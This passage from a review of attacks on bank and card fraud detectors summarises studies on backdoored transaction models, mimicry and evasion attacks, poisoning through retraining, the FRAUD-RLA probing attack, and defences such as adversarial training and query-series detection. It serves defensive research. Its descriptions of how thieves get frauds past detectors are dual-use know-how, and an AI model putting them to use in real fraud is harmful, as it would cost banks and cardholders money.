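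The researchers also trained a model on the poisoned card data with Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning. The model classified 99.97% of clean payments correctly and labelled every payment containing the trigger as fraud. Banks already retrain their models when the data shifts. Full retraining after such a shift cut the attack's success rate to between 19% and 24% for one kind of network on two other data sets, but left it above 90% for a second kind.

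Backdoor research on sequence models is further from banking. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, planted backdoors in time-series classifiers using unrelated data instead of the original training data. Keeping customer records secret therefore may not protect a bank that lets others handle its model. *TimeGuard* (2026) calls backdoor defences for time-series forecasting largely unexplored. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) includes a defence that scrambles a user's history and measures how much the recommendations vary. A bank could adapt this defence.

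Many detectors also assume a single trigger, but the transaction backdoors of 2023 use a different one for each class. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted up to ten triggers in the same image data. All four detection methods they tried struggled when the triggers led to different labels, and none of the four removal methods fully eliminated any trigger.

Researchers do not appear to have tested any backdoor detector on customers' transaction histories. Kovtun and colleagues did not, although their data sets are open and their networks are small enough that a university group could train hundreds of them.

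## Evading and poisoning a fraud detector built on real bank data

Planting a backdoor takes someone inside the bank or its supply chain. A thief who has taken over a customer's online account can only send payments, but researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, using online transfers from a large Italian bank, found that this can be enough to get past a fraud detector and perhaps to weaken its next version. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked six finished detectors. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues attacked detectors that a bank keeps retraining on new transfers.

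### Figures computed from a customer's history

A transfer order contains only an amount, a time, the recipient's account number and some details of the internet connection. The detectors in both studies use the amount and a few other direct details, but otherwise work on aggregated features, which the bank computes from the new transfer and the customer's earlier ones. Suppose a customer sent four transfers in the past 30 days, of €40, €60, €100 and €200, and a thief now sends €900 from the account to a stranger.

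| Aggregated feature | Value for the thief's transfer |
|---|---|
| Transfers in the past 30 days, including this one | 5 |
| Total sent in the past 30 days | €1,300 |
| Average amount in the past 30 days | €260 |
| Difference from the customer's earlier average | €800 |
| First transfer to this recipient | yes |

Paladini and colleagues computed 174 features for each transfer, over periods from an hour to a month, and each of their detectors used between 30 and 34 of them. The thief chooses the amount and the time, and changing either one changes several features at once. The money has to go to an account the thief can use, so the recipient will usually be new. An outsider has to guess which features the bank computes.

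Aggregation also defeats most attack methods developed for images. They adjust each input separately, so they might return a transfer with a count of 5, a total of €1,300 and an average of €150, which no real payments could produce. Carminati and colleagues tested three such methods in 2020, assuming an insider could write the aggregated figures directly into the bank's system. Two of them fooled the neural network used to design the attack more than 98% of the time. Only 16% of the resulting examples fooled a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the same data and features, and the changes to the figures were large.

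The Milan group therefore worked in the opposite direction. Its simulated thief proposes real transfers, computes the figures each would produce, and uses a substitute model to check whether the result looks like fraud. The thief sends only the transfers that the substitute classifies as legitimate.

### Mimicry attacks on BankSealer

The group's earlier work concerned BankSealer, a detector that the Italian bank has used. Carminati, Caron and colleagues, in *BankSealer* (2014), designed it to build a profile of each customer and to rank new transfers for a human analyst, with the most suspicious at the top. For every feature of a transfer, the profile records how common the value is in the customer's past, as a fraction f of the customer's most common value. The anomaly score adds these up with weights w, and the risk score multiplies the result by the amount:

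score = Σ w_i · log(1/f_i)

risk = amount × score

A customer's most common value gives f = 1 and adds nothing to the score. If two features each have a weight of 0.5, the amount is in the customer's usual range, and the recipient's country is a tenth as common as the usual one, the score is 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15. Multiplying by the amount gives a risk of 230 for a €200 transfer and 2,300 for a €2,000 transfer, if that amount is also usual for the customer. BankSealer also compares customers with one another, and keeps limits on how much and how often each one normally pays.

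In a mimicry attack, a thief disguises frauds as the customer's ordinary behaviour. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) assumes a thief who knows how BankSealer works and uses malware on the victim's computer to observe past transfers. It treats the fraud as an optimisation problem, in which the thief takes as much money as possible while keeping the risk scores low and the account's totals within normal limits.

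The data contained 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers. The bank knew of no frauds among them, so its experts helped the researchers create artificial ones. The table shows the share of frauds that BankSealer ranked in the top 1% of transfers.

| Type of fraud | Customers with enough history | All customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frauds, mixed | 81% | 76% |
| Mimicry, aiming for the lower half of the ranking | 19% | 5% |
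| Mimicry, aiming below the top quarter | 20% | 8% |

The frauds ranked higher than the thief intended. The top 5% of transfers included every fraud against customers with enough history, and the top 11% included every fraud. But the researchers estimated that the bank could check between 1% and 5% of transfers, and at 5% at least nine in ten alerts were false.

The study's main claim, that BankSealer still detects 70% to 80% of mimicry frauds, seems to come from tests in which the thief sent about 10,000 frauds instead of about 100. The published error rates imply that frauds made up a quarter or more of all transfers in those tests. Analysts would have had to check the same share of transfers to reach the claimed detection rate. The top 1% of BankSealer's ranking contained only 3% to 4% of the frauds.

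### Six detectors and four levels of knowledge

The 2020 evasion study used two sets of transfers from the same bank, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Both contained only genuine transfers, so the researchers again added artificial frauds, about 1% of the total, to train the detectors. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers it scored as most suspicious, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

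Every attacker in the study knows at least a month of the victim's past transfers, which came to 18 on average. The levels of knowledge differ in what else the attacker has:

- The black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and trains the substitute on the older data set, with features of the attacker's own choosing.
- The black-box attacker with data has the transfers on which the bank trained its detector, but doesn't know the features or the type of model.
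- The gray-box attacker knows which features the bank computes, but has only the older data and doesn't know the type of model.
- The white-box attacker uses the detector itself as the substitute.

The first three used a random forest as the substitute. The researchers simulated thieves with different plans. The table shows the largest plan, an attempt to take €24 million from 320 customers in transfers of €15,000. The active-learning system combines a network, which scores how unusual a transfer is, and a random forest, which learns from analysts' verdicts.

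| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Frauds that passed, black-box | Victims for whom the detector flagged a fraud, black-box | Money through, black-box | Money through, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Active learning | 90% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Gradient boosting | 94% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Neural network | 87% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
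| Logistic regression | 46% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| BankSealer | 12% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

The random forest resisted the attack best, even though the attacker's substitute model was also a random forest. Carminati and colleagues conclude that attacking it would not be worth the risk for a thief, who would have about a one in three chance of emptying an account unnoticed. The chance was nearly four in five against the neural network.

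Logistic regression missed more than half of ordinary frauds and BankSealer missed 88%, so a thief hardly needed an adversarial attack to get past either. BankSealer had done far better in the 2018 study, but in 2020 the researchers tuned all the other detectors and left it on the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which mainly made foreign transfers count as more suspicious.

Partial knowledge of the bank's system made little difference. In the plan shown in the table, 88% of the black-box attacker's frauds passed the neural network, compared with 87% for the attacker who had the bank's training data and 93% for the one who knew the features. In the contest over the credit default model, by contrast, attacks designed on the wrong type of model mostly failed. A likely reason is that the contestants searched for the particular changes that moved one model's score, whereas the thief here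 looks for transfers that seem normal for the customer, and a transfer that one detector classifies as normal will often pass another.

The white-box attacker sent only transfers that were certain to pass, so it was never caught, but it took less money than the black-box attacker against three of the six detectors. The black-box totals overstate the losses for a bank that freezes an account at the first alert, because the researchers counted every fraud that passed, including any that followed an alert on the same account.

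The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the lowest rate in the results is 45%, for the active-learning system against one of the smaller plans. The researchers also say that all their plans involved the same total amount, but the published figures come to €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the losses in euros can't be compared between plans.

### Undetected frauds in the training data

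Banks regularly retrain their detectors on recent transfers because customers' habits change. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers had designed most attacks for static systems, although fraud detection runs on a continuous stream of payments. Retraining lets a thief poison the detector as well as evade it. If a fraud passes and nobody reports it, the bank labels it genuine and trains the next detector on it, so the thief can corrupt the training data without being able to alter the labels.

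Suppose a crude detector flags any transfer above the midpoint between the average genuine amount and the average fraudulent amount. With nine genuine transfers averaging €100 and known frauds averaging €1,000, the limit is €550. A fraud of €500 passes, and the bank records it as genuine. When the bank retrains the detector with this record, the genuine average rises to (9 × 100 + 500)/10 = €140 and the limit rises to €570.

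Paladini and colleagues simulated this for two months against six detectors, retrained every week or every two weeks. They replaced BankSealer with a support vector machine, a model that separates frauds from genuine transfers with a single flat boundary. The training data included artificial frauds and a small number of real ones. In each run the thief attacked 30 customers, tried to take more after every success, and lost access to an account as soon as the detector flagged a fraud on it.

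The researchers tuned their six detectors to flag transfers readily. Each caught at least 90% of ordinary frauds but also flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers, and at least about four in five alerts were false. This sensitivity made the thief's task harder than in 2020, when detectors flagged only 1% of transfers.

The black-box thief's substitute rejected about nine in ten of the proposed frauds. Between 49% and 83% of the frauds the thief sent passed, depending on the detector and on how greedy the thief was. The total stolen from the 30 customers ranged from €42,000 to €350,000. Knowing the bank's features and retraining schedule again brought no consistent advantage. With a copy of the detector, the thief took between €213,000 and €1.03 million and was never caught.

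Retraining more often did not help the bank. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave mostly similar results, but against the neural network, the white-box attacker stole almost twice as much when the bank retrained weekly.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from poisoning. The thief's takings grew by 21% to 128% a week on average in the black-box tests, and the researchers attributed this to the altered detector. However, the thief was deliberately raising the amounts. An undetected fraud also enters the customer's averages immediately, so the next one looks less unusual even if the bank never retrains the detector. The planted frauds were few, at most about 114 among 475,767 transfers in the black-box and gray-box tests. Running the same attack against a detector that is never retrained would separate these causes, but none of the study's four experiments did so.

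*AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from the same group, tested frauds designed with gradient-based attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, against five detectors retrained every two weeks. These attacks stole far less than attacks that use only the substitute's output, except when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Biarese attributes this to the less precise substitutes used for gradient attacks. On raw purchase histories in 2021, the gradient attack had usually been stronger. Following a gradient is probably less useful when the attacker must turn the result back into a real transfer.

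### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training that works with any type of detector. At each retraining, the bank takes random genuine transfers and changes the details that a thief could not easily copy, such as the recipient and the connection. It leaves the amount and time unchanged, because a careful thief would imitate those. The bank then runs these simulated frauds through its detector, labels the ones it fails to flag as frauds, and retrains the detector with them in place of the original transfers.

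The table shows results for fortnightly retraining, averaged over the thief's three strategies. Each arrow points from the result without the countermeasure to the result with it.

| Detector | Victims protected, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 89% → 99% | €55,000 → €4,000 | €294,000 → €89,000 |
| Active learning | 85% → 87% | €53,000 → €49,000 | €274,000 → €207,000 |
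| Gradient boosting | 71% → 99% | €187,000 → €1,000 | €424,000 → €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | 63% → 90% | €256,000 → €63,000 | €673,000 → €295,000 |
| Support vector machine | 61% → 97% | €291,000 → €25,000 | €920,000 → €247,000 |
| Neural network | 59% → 81% | €267,000 → €114,000 | €502,000 → €326,000 |

The countermeasure helped gradient boosting the most, which stopped the thief completely in the gray-box tests. It helped the active-learning system least. With one of the three strategies, the black-box thief stole 32% more from that system with the countermeasure than without it.

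The white-box column reports a tougher test than the winning filter in the credit default contest has had, because the thief screened every fraud with a copy of the defended detector. The thief still went undetected but found fewer frauds that would pass. However, the method of proposing frauds stayed the same, and the same people designed both that method and the countermeasure. A thief who looked for new kinds of transfer might do better.

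Most of the frauds the countermeasure stopped were ones the thief sent at the start. A thief who got past that stage could sometimes increase the takings faster than without the countermeasure. With the support vector machine, the black-box thief who took the most risk stole 91% less in total, but the weekly growth rate of the takings nearly doubled.

It also increases false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flags 5% of a million genuine transfers would get between about 6,700 and 41,000 more false alarms.

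Other defences did little. Paladini and colleagues used two outlier detectors to remove unusual records from the training data, but losses rose about as often as they fell, which makes sense because the thief's transfers are designed to look normal. They also tried the standard adversarial training used for images on the neural network. With it, the black-box thief stole 13% more and the white-box thief 6% less.

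### A detector that reads payments in order

None of the detectors in the 2020 and 2023 studies takes a sequence of payments as input. Their neural networks use a fixed set of figures, and even BankSealer's customer profiles leave out the order of past transfers. The results therefore can't be applied directly to the recurrent networks and transformers described earlier.

The group has tested one sequence model under attack, a transformer that Fernández Rodríguez, Papale and colleagues built in *A Natural Language Processing Approach for Financial Fraud Detection* (2022). It reads up to 1,024 of a customer's past transfers and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. For each feature, such as the amount or the internet provider, the network gives a probability p to the value that actually occurs. The value's dissimilarity score is −log p, so less likely values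 score higher. An amount range with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. A final layer combines these scores into a probability of fraud.

The researchers compared the detector with four others, first on a mixture of ordinary frauds and then in a gray-box attack. The attacker had the bank's transfers from 2012–13, trained a random forest on them and altered each fraud until the forest classified it as legitimate. The table shows the share of frauds each detector caught.

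| Detector | Ordinary frauds | Gray-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Isolation forest (outlier detector) | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| One-class support vector machine (outlier detector) | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The transformer was clearly the best under attack, flagging only 2% of genuine transfers, but it still missed 44% of the frauds. Fernández Rodríguez and colleagues attribute its advantage to the way it models each customer, whereas the other models learn a general boundary between frauds and genuine transfers.

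The choice of substitute favoured the transformer, because the attacker designed every fraud to get past a random forest. This explains why the random forest detector collapsed. The researchers ran no attack with a transformer as the substitute. In the credit default contest, gradient boosting also looked safe until the attackers used a boosting model themselves. The researchers did not simulate poisoning either. Any undetected frauds would immediately enter the input of a network that predicts the next transfer from the last 1,024.

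They also built a detector that combined an LSTM with two tree-based models. Its performance on ordinary frauds, relative to a random forest on the same data, was about the same as the transformer's, but they did not attack it.

### The need for the victim's history

In 2025, researchers working on card fraud objected that these attacks require the thief to know the victim's past transactions. They argued that in practice the thief would have to put malware on the victim's device and monitor it, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. Few thieves could do this to many customers, which limits the damage to the bank's system as a whole.

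Carminati and colleagues partly explained in 2020 how an attacker could get a customer's transaction history. A thief who phishes a customer's login details and one-time password can read past transfers in the online account, and one month of them is enough for the attack. This explanation fits online transfers, because the thief must get into the account anyway to send money. It does not cover a thief who has only a stolen card number. That thief would have to learn by seeing which payments the bank accepts, a different kind of attack that researchers have since studied.

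Poisoning is also less certain to work in practice. Paladini and colleagues assume that the thief can follow each victim's transfers throughout the attack, and they name financial malware as the realistic way to do it. They also assume that the bank protects a customer only after its own detector raises an alert. But in the costliest black-box simulation, the 30 victims lost about €11,700 each within two months, and many people would notice and call the bank, which could then relabel the frauds and remove them from its training data. Malware might delay this by altering the web pages a victim sees, as the banking Trojans described in the 2018 study do, but the researchers knew of none then that could carry out a mimicry attack.

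The Milan group thinks training data is harder for an attacker to get than the victim's history. The attacker needs a large set of real transfers to train the substitute, and banks guard theirs closely. In the black-box experiments, the older data set came from the same bank as the detector, so these studies do not show whether a substitute trained on another bank's customers would work. If it worked much worse, the black-box figures would considerably overstate the risk to a bank whose records had never leaked.

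## An attacker who learns from accepted and declined card payments

A thief who has only a stolen card number cannot see the cardholder's past payments, but can see whether each new payment goes through. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a program could learn from these outcomes alone. The team attacked its own fraud detectors, which it had trained on public and artificial data.

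### Every probe is also a fraud

An attacker can usually test many altered images on an image classifier before finding one that fools it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that one standard method needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries to build an adversarial image against an undefended model, and another needs 30,000 to 35,000. The failed queries do the attacker little harm because only the final image has to work.

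A card thief can test an attack only by making real payments with stolen cards. If the bank accepts a payment, the thief has the money. If the bank declines it, it may block the card, and the thief has a limited number of cards. Lunghi and colleagues therefore count successes from the first attempt.

They also drop the usual condition that the altered input must look normal to a person, because few payments ever reach a human investigator.

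The study divides the features of a payment into three groups. The thief controls some, such as the amount, and knows but can't change others, such as the type of card. The rest are hidden, mainly those the bank computes from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal (the shop's card machine or web checkout). The thief may know roughly how the bank computes these features but does not have the model.

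This thief is weaker than those in the BankSealer attacks, who could read a victim's past transfers. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the cardholder's habits do not affect most fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) also concludes from industrial payment data that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal.

### Learning from yes and no

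In reinforcement learning, a program chooses an action, receives a reward, and learns to choose well-rewarded actions more often. In this attack, the action is a payment, and the reward is 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The program starts without a copy of the detector or any sample of genuine payments.

The attacker has to balance exploring (trying new kinds of payment) against exploiting (repeating what has worked). Suppose one kind of payment passes half the time, and a better kind passes 80% of the time but takes 20 attempts to find, of which only 4 succeed. With 100 attempts, the attacker can expect 50 successes by staying with the first kind and 4 + 80 × 0.8 = 68 by searching first. With 30 attempts, the attacker can expect 15 by staying and only 4 + 10 × 0.8 = 12 by searching.

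FRAUD-RLA handles this balance with a small neural network. Write x_c for the figures the thief controls, x_k for the known ones and x_u for the hidden ones. The network takes x_k as input and produces a normal distribution, from which the program draws the payment:

x_c ~ N(μ, Σ)

reward = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)

The detector f outputs 1 for a declined payment and 0 for an accepted one. The mean μ of the program's distribution is its current best guess at a payment that will pass. The covariance Σ determines how far the program's attempts vary from that guess and which features vary together. Lunghi and colleagues let the program learn Σ as well as μ because the features of a payment are correlated. For example, payments at luxury shops tend to be large. The wider the distribution, the more the program explores new payments instead of exploiting its current guess.

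A second network, the critic, predicts the chance that a payment will pass. If it predicts 0.3 and the detector accepts the payment, the result is 0.7 better than expected, and the program becomes much more likely to try similar payments. If the detector refuses it, the result is 0.3 worse than expected, and the program becomes somewhat less likely to try them. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits each adjustment so that one lucky payment doesn't redirect the search. The researchers used the same settings in every experiment because a thief could not tune them in advance.

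### The detectors and the data

The team tested two detectors, a random forest and a feed-forward neural network, which takes a fixed set of figures and does not read a sequence. In front of each stood a simple rule that rejected any payment with a value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The three sources of data were:

- a public simulator in which artificial customers pay at artificial terminals, and which keeps the meaning of each feature;
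- about 250,000 real card payments by Europeans in September 2013, whose publishers had replaced most of the original features with mathematical mixtures of them to protect privacy;
- three sets of artificial points with no connection to payments, which ranged from easy to hard to classify.

The researchers compared FRAUD-RLA with simple imitation attacks, which fit a statistical distribution to a sample of genuine payments and draw the figures the attacker controls from it. The imitation attacks do not learn from declined payments, but they had the advantage of seeing genuine payments, which FRAUD-RLA did not. They worked about as well with a sample of 1,000 payments as with the whole training set.

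### Results on simulated payments

The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that passed on the simulator's data. Each figure is an average over all attempts, including the first, and the imitation column shows the best of the imitation attacks.

| Detector | History figures hidden from the thief | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
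| Neural network | Terminal's | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Customer's | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | Both | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | None | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | Terminal's | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | Customer's | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | Both | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The rows with both histories hidden most closely match the situation of a thief with a stolen card number. Against the neural network, the attacker had 60 payments declined in the first 300 attempts and only about 120 in all 4,000. Judging by the averages, more than 97% of attempts 301 to 1,000 were accepted.

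Oddly, the network was easiest to fool when the thief controlled the fewest values, which left the program less to search. In the same position, imitating typical payments worked only a third of the time, so looking typical was usually not enough to outweigh a suspicious history. The program probably found less typical values that affected the network's output so strongly that the history hardly mattered.

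The forest resisted the attack when both histories were hidden. The program learned almost nothing over 4,000 attempts and got 28% of them past the forest, compared with about 18% of ordinary frauds in the test data. The two detectors were equally accurate on ordinary payments, so the usual comparison would have given a bank no reason to prefer the forest.

### Results on real payments

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that random forests are more robust than neural networks, which agrees with the Milan group's 2020 results. But the forest was much weaker on real card payments than on simulated ones. When the thief controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and could not see the rest, 64% of the frauds got past the forest across 4,000 attempts, and 96% got past the neural network. With the best imitation attack, 34% got past the forest and 26% got past the neural network. When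 the thief controlled half the features, about 90% of the frauds got past the forest.

The artificial points suggest that the forest's results vary with how much the two classes overlap. When the thief controlled a quarter of the features, at most 7% of attempts passed the forest where the classes lay far apart, but 61% passed where they overlapped. The neural network accepted between 84% and 96% of attempts in all three sets.

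The researchers' claim that FRAUD-RLA is the most effective attack on card fraud detection holds only when much is hidden from the attacker. When the attacker controlled every feature, imitation did better against the random forest on both simulated payments (0.86 against 0.75) and real ones (0.99 against 0.91). It also did better on the medium-difficulty points, where it always passed and FRAUD-RLA passed about half the time. But no attacker controls every feature, so the cases that favour FRAUD-RLA are more realistic.

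### How far the results carry over to a bank

In some ways, the experiments made the thief's task harder than it would be in practice. The researchers trained and tested the detectors on equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments. Going by the published precision and recall, both detectors would decline about 4% of genuine payments on the simulator's data. Few banks could refuse that many, and a more lenient detector would let more frauds through. The rule against extreme values is also too strict for real use. If it covered ten independent features, it would reject 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of genuine payments.

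The experiments also made the attacker's task easier in other ways. The detectors never changed during an attack, although banks keep updating theirs. The attacker got every answer immediately, and each one was about fraud, whereas a bank also declines payments because the account is empty or the expiry date is wrong. All the controlled features were continuous numbers, but a real thief also has to choose among merchant categories. On the real data, the researchers picked the controlled features at random from the mathematical mixtures. A thief could not set these separately, because changing the amount or the time would change many of them at once.

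The number of attempts matters most, because three hundred payments take a large supply of cards if the bank blocks each card it refuses. The program also treated every payment as a separate event, so it never had to deal with the rise in a card's payment count after several quick purchases, which is one of the first things a bank checks. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is no immediate threat to any live system, partly because of limits on payment frequency.

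None of FRAUD-RLA's targets was a sequence model. A transformer that takes in the cardholder's last few hundred payments has far more input that the thief can neither see nor change, which should help if the model relies on it. But accepted frauds would enter that input too, as they would with the Milan group's transformer. Nobody has reported a test of FRAUD-RLA against such a model. As a related defence, the FRAUD-RLA team plans to train detectors to rely mainly on features that the thief can't control or see. The contest over the credit default model showed a drawback of this approach: a model limited to information the attackers couldn't alter predicted default less well.

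### Searching by evolution

*Evolutionary Adversarial Attacks on Payment Systems* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack on card fraud models that tried to save queries in a different way. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes candidate payments and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model, and it needs no gradients. Kumar and colleagues compared several ordinary detectors on two large public sets of card payments, then attacked the best one. Their method needed far fewer queries than three established black-box attacks and could reuse information from earlier successes. The lower query count is weak evidence that a thief could use the method, because the established attacks came from research on images, where extra queries matter little. A thief would also need to know how many payments the bank refuses during the attack, which FRAUD-RLA tries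 to keep low.

### Limits on attempts

The most direct defense against an attacker who learns by trying is to limit the number of attempts. In the invented example above, cutting the limit from 100 attempts to 30 made exploring no longer worthwhile. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) proposes tightening controls as soon as an attack seems to have begun. According to its analysis, an attack usually starts with several small payments before the large ones. Its system estimates the intensity of fraud from the rate of payments, errors, and unusual times and places.

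A limit on attempts per card does little against someone with hundreds of cards, so the bank has to count attempts by something the cards share, such as a device, account or shop. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a wave of card fraud on a platform in South-East Asia in early 2025. Staff first responded with emergency limits on the number of top-ups, their failure rate and their amounts. In later tests on the data, the most useful of the platform's weak warning signs was a general check for tampered or shared devices. The attackers had reused devices to keep their costs down.

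*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a telltale pattern in payment histories from Ant International, a global payment company. Someone tries several cards for the same amount, fails, and then tries several cards for a lower amount. A fixed rule based on this pattern, covering 6 to 12 consecutive payments, matched 35 of 885 histories that ended in fraud (4%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%).

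The rule is specific but catches few frauds. It would also raise many false alarms in a normal stream of payments. If one history in 1,000 ended in fraud, only about 1.6% of flagged histories would be fraudulent. He and colleagues offer the rule to analysts as a clue to where to look, which suits it better than blocking payments automatically.

### What a refusal gives away

Some attacks on image classifiers use the model's probabilities, and Lee and colleagues note that a defender can easily counter these attacks by rounding the probabilities or adding noise. A card payment doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, but FRAUD-RLA needs only the decision to accept or decline, which the bank can't hide from the person paying.

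The bank can hide its reason for declining a payment, so that a thief can't tell suspected fraud from an empty account, but this gives only modest protection. Suppose one kind of payment passes 80% of the time and another 20%, and the bank also declines a tenth of the payments that would have passed, for unrelated reasons. The rates become 72% and 18%, and the thief would need only about a third more attempts to tell the two kinds apart with the same confidence.

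Delaying the answer hinders the attacker more, because a program that learns from each answer has to wait for it. A shop can accept an order and investigate before it sends the goods, which leaves the thief without a clear answer for hours or days. Lunghi and colleagues list delayed answers among the conditions they have not yet tested. The defence suits physical goods better than cash withdrawals or gift cards, which the thief can use immediately.

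### Retraining on probes

Thieves who probe a detector leave traces. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that rests on one of them, namely that frauds tend to gather just below the line at which the company would investigate an order. They derive the line from the expected profit of each choice. Amazon should let an order of value v pass if its estimated probability of fraud is below

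s_max = (c + f + v·m) / (v·(m + d) + f)

where c is the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, m the profit margin and d the share of the price lost to a fraud. With invented values of c = $10, f = $20, m = 0.1 and d = 0.9, a $50 order passes below a probability of 0.50 and a $500 order only below 0.15. Under such a rule a thief who keeps lowering the amount after a refusal will sooner or later get through, which fits the pattern that He and colleagues found.

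FraudFox combines several risk scores and adjusts their weights as investigators settle more cases. An order at distance D from the line has weight β·e^(−αD), so the cases nearest the line, where probing thieves end up, have the most influence. With β = 1 and α = 2, the weight is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Butler and colleagues show that losses fell after the launch but give no amounts. Their only controlled test used two artificial risk scores, one good and one useless, which swapped roles halfway through. The system recovered from the swap, and a version that forgets old cases recovered faster.

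He and colleagues retrain fraud detectors in anticipation of the next fraud. FRAUD-RLA starts with a known reward, an accepted payment, and searches for behaviour that gets payments accepted. Their program instead starts with the recorded behaviour of fraudsters, infers what rewards would explain it, and then generates new fraudulent histories in the same style. A model of the payment system supplies the acceptances and refusals. The company adds these artificial histories to the training data for its detectors.

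In a 30-day trial on live payments, this raised the share of all frauds found in the highest-scoring 2% of payments from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. It caught 393 more fraudulent payments, worth $9,738. In tests on past data, repeating real frauds in the training data gave the company's main transformer about two-thirds of the gain. On a public data set that did not record refusals, the artificial histories lowered that transformer's ROC AUC by 2.5 percentage points. The program imitates what criminals have already done, whereas FRAUD-RLA can find payments that no criminal has tried.

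Any defence that relies on retraining risks responding too slowly. The neural network accepted 80% of FRAUD-RLA's first 300 frauds, a number that an organised group might send in a day. If the network were retrained a week later, most of the loss would already have happened. The retraining data would also count any unreported frauds as genuine payments, as in the Milan group's simulations.

### Detecting the series

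A detector can also look for signs that an attacker is learning from the model's answers. Lee and colleagues built one for image classifiers that first finds similar queries in a series, then tests whether the model's scores for them follow a trend. An attacker bases each query on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores drift in one direction. Stills from a security camera also resemble each other, but their scores go up and down without a pattern.

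The second stage uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether successive values in a series are related:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρ_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, ρ_k is the correlation between scores that lie k steps apart, and the sum runs over the chosen values of k. With 15 queries and only k = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 15 × 17 × 0.36 / 14 ≈ 6.6, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.6, for which the probability is 20%. Lee and colleagues raise the alarm when this probability is below 2.5%, so their detector would flag only the first series.

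The new detector flagged all 100 attack series in each of two image collections and none of the 300 harmless ones. Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone, also caught every attack but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless series. In a mixed stream of attack and harmless queries, the new detector recognised an attack after about 20 queries on average for small images and 45 for larger ones. That would be early enough to stop FRAUD-RLA against the random forest, where it learned slowly, but against the neural network some of the losses would already have occurred.

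The first stage would not work on payments without changes, because two genuine €20 grocery purchases are nearly identical, while an exploring program sends payments that differ widely. A bank would have to group payments by device, shop or account instead, and then test whether the fraud scores within a group fall steadily. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker with several accounts can evade detectors that check each account separately, and a thief with hundreds of cards is already in that position. They also criticise detectors that look for many queries near the decision boundary, because an attacker who sends such queries has nearly succeeded. FraudFox runs that risk, since it learns from frauds near the boundary after they have happened.

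## FraudBench: how the test method changes the verdict on a model

The success rate of an attack depends on what the researchers let the attacker change. The contest over the credit default model, for example, kept each new amount within a set range. Without such limits, an attack can fool a model with a record that no bank could ever receive, such as a payment from a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much this matters. They attacked the same fraud and credit models under several sets of rules, and on one data set the number of realistic successes rose from fewer than four to almost 3,000. (Pai and Xian's *FraudBench* (2026) is an unrelated test of conversational agents that handle bank accounts.)

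### A loan record that cannot exist

The best example comes from the loans of Lending Club. Each record gives the amount borrowed, the interest rate, the term and the monthly instalment, and a formula ties the four together:

instalment = P · r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here P is the amount, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. For $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1 + r)^n is about 1.431, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.431 / 0.431, or about $332.

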